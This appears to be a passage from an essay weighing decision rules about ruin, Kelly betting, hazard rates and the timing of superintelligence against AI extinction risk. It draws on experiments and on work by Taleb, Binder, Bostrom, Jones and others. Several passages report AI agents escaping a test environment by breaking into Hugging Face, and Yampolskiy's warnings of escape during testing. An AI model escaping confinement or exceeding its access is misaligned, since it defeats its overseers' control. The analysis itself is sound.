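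The growth rule predicts risk neutrality on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, a shift of 1 on a scale where risk neutrality is 0 and logarithmic utility is 1. Meder and colleagues estimated an average shift of 1.001, with a 95% credible interval from 0.829 to 1.172, and every participant became more risk-averse on the multiplicative day. The results matched the prediction less closely in the 25 choices each day where the two utilities most clearly favored different options. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but 49% of the time on the additive day, when the rule predicted that they would favor the other option.

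Doctor and colleagues dispute the interpretation. Participants received only the final payout, so a proper test of expected utility would apply it to that payout, not to each choice separately. Multiplied gains are also harder to predict than added ones, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot work out. Either of these could make participants more cautious even if they did not care about long-run growth.

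Follow-up evidence is limited. Meder and colleagues mention one partial replication, but it tested how well people could tell the images apart and did not repeat the main result. *Are risk preferences optimal?* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2023) sets out a randomised trial of the same question, and the team's later paper, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2024), argues that the theory does predict choices. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* (2022) reports that when researchers in Brussels gave simpler gambles to economics students, those under time pressure made choices closer to the growth-optimal ones.

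Even a perfect replication would not support the third premise, because people who maximise growth may have good reasons or may be following a habit that suits ordinary money. Meder and colleagues found that participants closer to the predicted values earned higher growth rates. This shows that the rule serves people who want growth, but not that they should want it above all else. Participants in the Danish experiment also faced no risk of ruin, because no image could multiply their wealth by zero.

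### Treating ruin as infinitely bad

Taleb and colleagues reach the same refusal with a different argument. They measure harm by adding up the damage over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any non-zero probability of ruin then carries an infinite expected harm, and they say that potential gains, being "necessarily finite", can never balance it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies and that the only acceptable strategy is to remove ruin from the possible outcomes.

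This rule has the same defect as the logarithm. A 10% chance of an infinite loss and a 0.1% chance of one have the same expected loss, so the rule does not rank the safer option higher. Taleb and colleagues extend the argument to cases where the best estimate of the probability is zero but some uncertainty remains. Almost any action, including doing nothing, could then have an infinite expected loss. They avoid this result only by separately excluding risks that are "practically" zero, and treating ruin as an infinite loss does not determine which risks qualify.

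The claim that harm is infinite while gains are finite is also doubtful. If permanent damage counts as infinite because it affects every future year, then so should a permanent improvement, such as the eradication of a disease. The sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss is undefined. Humanity's future may also be finite. If some other danger carried a constant one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average. Losing those years would be an immense but finite harm.

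Taleb and colleagues are right that one disaster that kills everyone is worse than ten that each kill a tenth of the world's population, because survivors of the smaller disasters can rebuild and have descendants. A decision rule can reflect this by treating ruin as a very large but finite harm. If that harm is a million times as large as a project's benefit, the project is worth the risk only when the chance of ruin is below about one in a million. A one-in-a-trillion risk would pass, and a 0.1% risk would rank as better than a 10% risk even though both fail. The drawbacks are that someone must estimate how bad ruin is and that a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh it.

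### Minimising ruin first

People who want to keep the third premise in full can instead solve the ranking problem without infinite numbers, by choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin and considering benefits only to break ties. They would then choose a 0.1% risk of ruin over a 10% risk, and refuse the 90/10 game if refusing is safer.

But exact ties almost never happen, so benefits would almost never affect the choice. A policy that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999999% would take priority over one that cured every disease but left the risk at 10%. Society would have to put every spare resource into whatever reduced the total risk most, such as preventing asteroid strikes, for as long as any reduction was possible. The choice between two policies could also depend on the ninth decimal place of a probability that nobody can estimate to even one decimal place.

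A milder fix caps the probability of ruin and lets people weigh benefits freely below the cap. Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty (Utility, Decision)*, examined constraints on ruin alongside several kinds of utility function. With a cap of 20%, a player of the 90/10 game could take two rounds, for a total ruin risk of 19%, but not a third, which would raise the total to 27%. If the player applied the cap to each round separately, every round would be allowed, and continued play would almost certainly end the world.

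## Counting the exposures and the risks of the alternative

The argument's fourth premise is that exposure to AI risk repeats. The writer Scott Alexander combined this idea with the Kelly criterion in his essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (March 2023). He imagines a gambler who guesses coin tosses correctly 75% of the time and bets at even money. If the gambler stakes half their wealth on each toss, as the Kelly criterion recommends, it grows by about 14% a toss in the long run. Staking everything each time gives a higher expected value but only a 6% chance of avoiding bankruptcy over ten tosses.

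Alexander considers technology a great bet overall. Most technologies fail in limited ways, so society loses only part of what it has. A technology that could destroy the world puts everything at stake. If civilisation took ten such gambles at even odds, its chance of survival would be 1 in 1,024. Alexander still allows some risk of destroying the world. Strict Kelly betting allows none, so he needs another rule for deciding how much risk is too much.

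Some readers replied that AI research is many small bets. A chess program, a chatbot and an image generator were separate projects, and developers can expand what works and slow down after a failure. But the size of a bet is the amount that could be lost, so even a project with a 1% chance of ending civilisation stakes all of it. Going step by step helps if early failures are survivable and developers learn enough from them to make later steps safer.

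Other readers objected that the Kelly criterion presupposes logarithmic utility. Kelly's growth result does not depend on that assumption, although someone with different values may have no reason to maximise growth. Alexander's ten gambles look bad even without the Kelly criterion. On expected value, a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival is worth taking only if the surviving world would be more than 1,024 times as valuable as the present one. For someone whose utility is the square root of value, it would have to be more than a million times as valuable. The gambles look this bad mainly because Alexander assumes even odds for each one. If each technology had a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, civilisation would have a 99.999% chance of surviving all ten.

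### When repeated risks add up to ruin

Whether repetition leads to ruin depends on the hazard rate, the probability of ruin in a given period if ruin has not yet happened. If the hazard rates in successive periods are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving *n* periods is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

If no single period brings certain ruin, this product approaches a limit above zero when the hazard rates have a finite sum, and otherwise approaches zero. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% after a century and approaches zero over time. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the hazard rates add up to 20% and the chance of surviving for ever is 81%.

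A falling risk does not always prevent eventual ruin. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the period. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls to 59% after 100 periods and 24% after a million, and eventually approaches zero. The fourth premise therefore needs evidence about how quickly the risk falls, as well as evidence of a steady supply of new AI systems.

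Yampolskiy believes that no amount of research can make superintelligence safe. In his September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he compared the task to building a perpetual-motion device, because developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the system becomes and even if someone hacks it. He said he puts the chance of extinction above 99% to express this impossibility, and that the individual nines have no separate meaning.

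However, survival does not require perfection. In the halving example, humanity probably survives even though the risk never reaches zero. A mistake also has to be irreversible to count as ruin. OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment recently broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Yampolskiy sees this as confirming his 2012 prediction that AI would escape confinement. The incident is good evidence that containment fails, but this failure was not ruinous.

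His argument about power is stronger. No society has ever produced a perfectly safe person, he says, but people can restrain one another because they are roughly equal in strength and intelligence. They would lose that protection against a system far more capable than all of them. If he is right, any serious mistake by such a system could be final, and each year of its operation would be another exposure to that risk.

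Superintelligence might instead be a single gamble, because the first such system could either destroy humanity or protect it from later ones. Taleb's story of a gambler who returns to the casino every day would then not apply to this gamble, but it might apply to a world without superintelligence.

### Building now or waiting

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) separates the one-off danger of deploying superintelligence from the continuing danger of living without its protection against threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If the continuing danger never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity eventually goes extinct without superintelligence, by the same arithmetic that supports the fourth premise. Deploying it with any chance of success is then better in the long run than never deploying it, and the remaining decision is how long to wait.

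Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity without advanced AI faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, which gives it a 37% chance of surviving 500 years. Suppose also that building AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction, but success cuts the yearly risk to 0.02%. The chance of surviving 500 years is then 86.0%. If humanity instead waits 20 years while safety research cuts the 5% risk to 1%, the chance is 86.4%. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

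| Change to the invented numbers | Never build | Build now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Waiting cuts the AI risk only to 2% | 36.8% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| Yearly risk without AI is 0.3% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 84.7% |
| AI leaves the yearly risk at 0.2% | 36.8% | 34.9% | 36.4% |

The choice between building now and waiting is close because two effects nearly cancel. Waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 95% to 99%, a relative gain of 4.2%, but 20 more years without AI's protection reduce the chance of survival by 3.5%. Never building does badly in the first three rows only because AI is assumed to remove most other dangers. In the last row, AI does not remove them, and never building is the safest option. If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence would remain dangerous for as long as it runs, the actual risks are closer to those in the last row,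 or worse.

The table also assumes that everyone waits. Unlike a gambler who leaves the casino, a country that holds back is still exposed to the risk from AI built elsewhere. Suppose a ban might push the work to a less careful developer, who would go ahead immediately with a 10% risk of extinction. On the original numbers, building now is safer than attempting to wait if the chance of the work moving to that developer is above about 9%.

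Binder's general rule is that humanity should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the deployment risk shrinks at a rate *k* a year and the other risks are λ a year, humanity should launch once the deployment risk has fallen to λ/(*k* + λ), which is about 1% when *k* is 10% and λ is 0.1%.

A government that fears for its own survival would use a larger λ. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, it would accept a deployment risk of about 9% under the same formula. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity if it made deployment safe enough for a frightened government but not for everyone else.

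### Russian roulette or surgery?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts a different background risk, the ordinary deaths of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette.

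Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

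The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and the acceptable risk is much lower if waiting makes the launch safer. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is once it drops below about 19%. A launch with a 5% starting risk would go ahead immediately, while one with a 50% starting risk would wait about nine years. The formula is nearly the same as Binder's. Most of the gap between a 19% limit and a 1% limit comes from using a 2.5% yearly risk of individual death instead of a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction.

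Bostrom would move quickly until a system is capable enough to deploy, then consider a pause of months or a few years before its full release. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. Yampolskiy warns in the same interview that a superintelligent system could escape during testing. If one did, the pause would start too late to prevent the exposure.

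A badly run pause could also increase the risk. Bostrom notes that work could move into secret programmes or to less cooperative states, and that AI capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends because chips and algorithms kept improving. Enforcing the pause could lead towards totalitarian control, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He attaches no probabilities to these outcomes and says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. Even so, because these outcomes are possible, the fifth premise, that holding AI back carries no comparable risk of ruin, needs its own defence.

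The surgery comparison also assumes that there is no other treatment. Yampolskiy favours narrow AI tools, such as a program that only predicts how proteins fold, and expects them to help cure diseases without the dangers of a general system. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source could justify a much longer delay, because more people would live to see a safer launch.

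More seriously, his calculation counts only people alive today. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimise extinction risk. An average of life-years also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, although only the second is certain to leave survivors who can rebuild. The 97% limit leaves out the loss that Taleb and colleagues care about most, so it does not refute their argument.

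The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that many people care about future generations and would not accept a substantial risk of death in exchange for a very long life. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike a patient who agrees to an operation, a developer who launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone.

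### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people richer. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

His answer depends on how much people value being alive. He estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop using the AI once the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which is 10 here. Under logarithmic utility, the multiple rises from 6 to 10 when the logarithm of consumption rises by 4, which means people are about 55 times richer. Reaching that level takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

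| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls from 10 to 5. People already value life more highly than that, so the society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

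Logarithmic utility can accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while the Kelly criterion, which also uses a logarithm, accepts none, because the two apply the logarithm to different quantities. Kelly takes the logarithm of total wealth, which ruin reduces to zero, so ruin has a value of minus infinity. Jones takes the logarithm of consumption only for people who are alive, and gives death a utility of zero. Life today has a utility of 6 on this scale, and doubling consumption adds 0.69. Extinction is then a large but finite loss, and one doubling is worth up to about a 10% chance of it. In Cowen's game, which has a 90% chance of doubling the world's value and a 10% chance of destroying it, someone with this utility function would play exactly one round if doubling the world's value meant doubling consumption.

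Jones also models a single extinction risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. With 10% growth and no medical benefits, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has a ceiling. Longer lives raise them far more, because extra years of life do not lose value in his model the way extra consumption does. If the AI also halves mortality, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits with 10% growth become 29% and 26.5%.

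Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. If lives don't get longer, it makes Jones's society more cautious, because extinction would destroy more that the society values. If lives do get longer, every future generation benefits too, and in one version the society accepts a risk of more than 90%. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% risk of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would not.

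Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, drew on Jones's work in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*. He multiplies the welfare of each future year by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Extinction therefore removes all later welfare, whereas a recession lowers it for a while. Leigh wants governments to consider how a new technology changes the hazard rate as well as how much it adds to output. He says that doubling both GDP and extinction risk is a much less impressive result than a society's national accounts suggest. How much less impressive depends on the initial risk, since doubling a one-in-a-billion risk matters far less than doubling a 10% risk.

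Leigh also discusses spending more on protection, which neither a ban nor a race provides. Growth can make people safer if it pays for better defences, but companies profit from more capable AI while the benefits of safety go mostly to others. He therefore expects markets to spend too little on safety. He reports that in some versions of a later model by Jones, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations.

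### Futures worse than extinction

The ruin argument treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), considers worse futures, in which billions of people live in misery for a very long time. He shows that a risk-averse rule can then rank hastening extinction above preventing it.

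Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes less. He illustrates it with a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but preferring the first seems reasonable. At the level of risk aversion he uses for humanity, she would choose even a certain 35 species over the gamble.

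In his example, the probability of a billion-year happy future is one in 100,000, and that of an equally long miserable future is one in 10 million. Their values are equally far from zero, so under expected value the happy future matters 100 times as much, and preventing extinction is worthwhile. Risk aversion cuts the weight of the happy future to about one in 32 million and raises that of the miserable one to about one in 7 million. The miserable future now matters more, so a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity ranks above one that tries to prevent extinction.

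Pettigrew does not endorse that conclusion. He expects many readers to reject the assumptions about value that lead to it, and remains agnostic himself. He also argues that a chooser should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse people whom a decision affects, so the result would also apply to choosers who are not risk-averse themselves. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, deny that other people's attitudes to risk should count in this way. They find it especially problematic to count the attitudes of future people, because the choice affects who will exist. They also argue that hastening extinction would be wrong even if considerable risk aversion were justified.

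Pettigrew's result does not make building AI look safer. Yampolskiy warns in the interview that superintelligence could cause suffering so severe that people would wish they were dead. If that is possible, a risk-averse rule might count against building AI because of the miserable futures it could create, even if AI made humanity more likely to survive.
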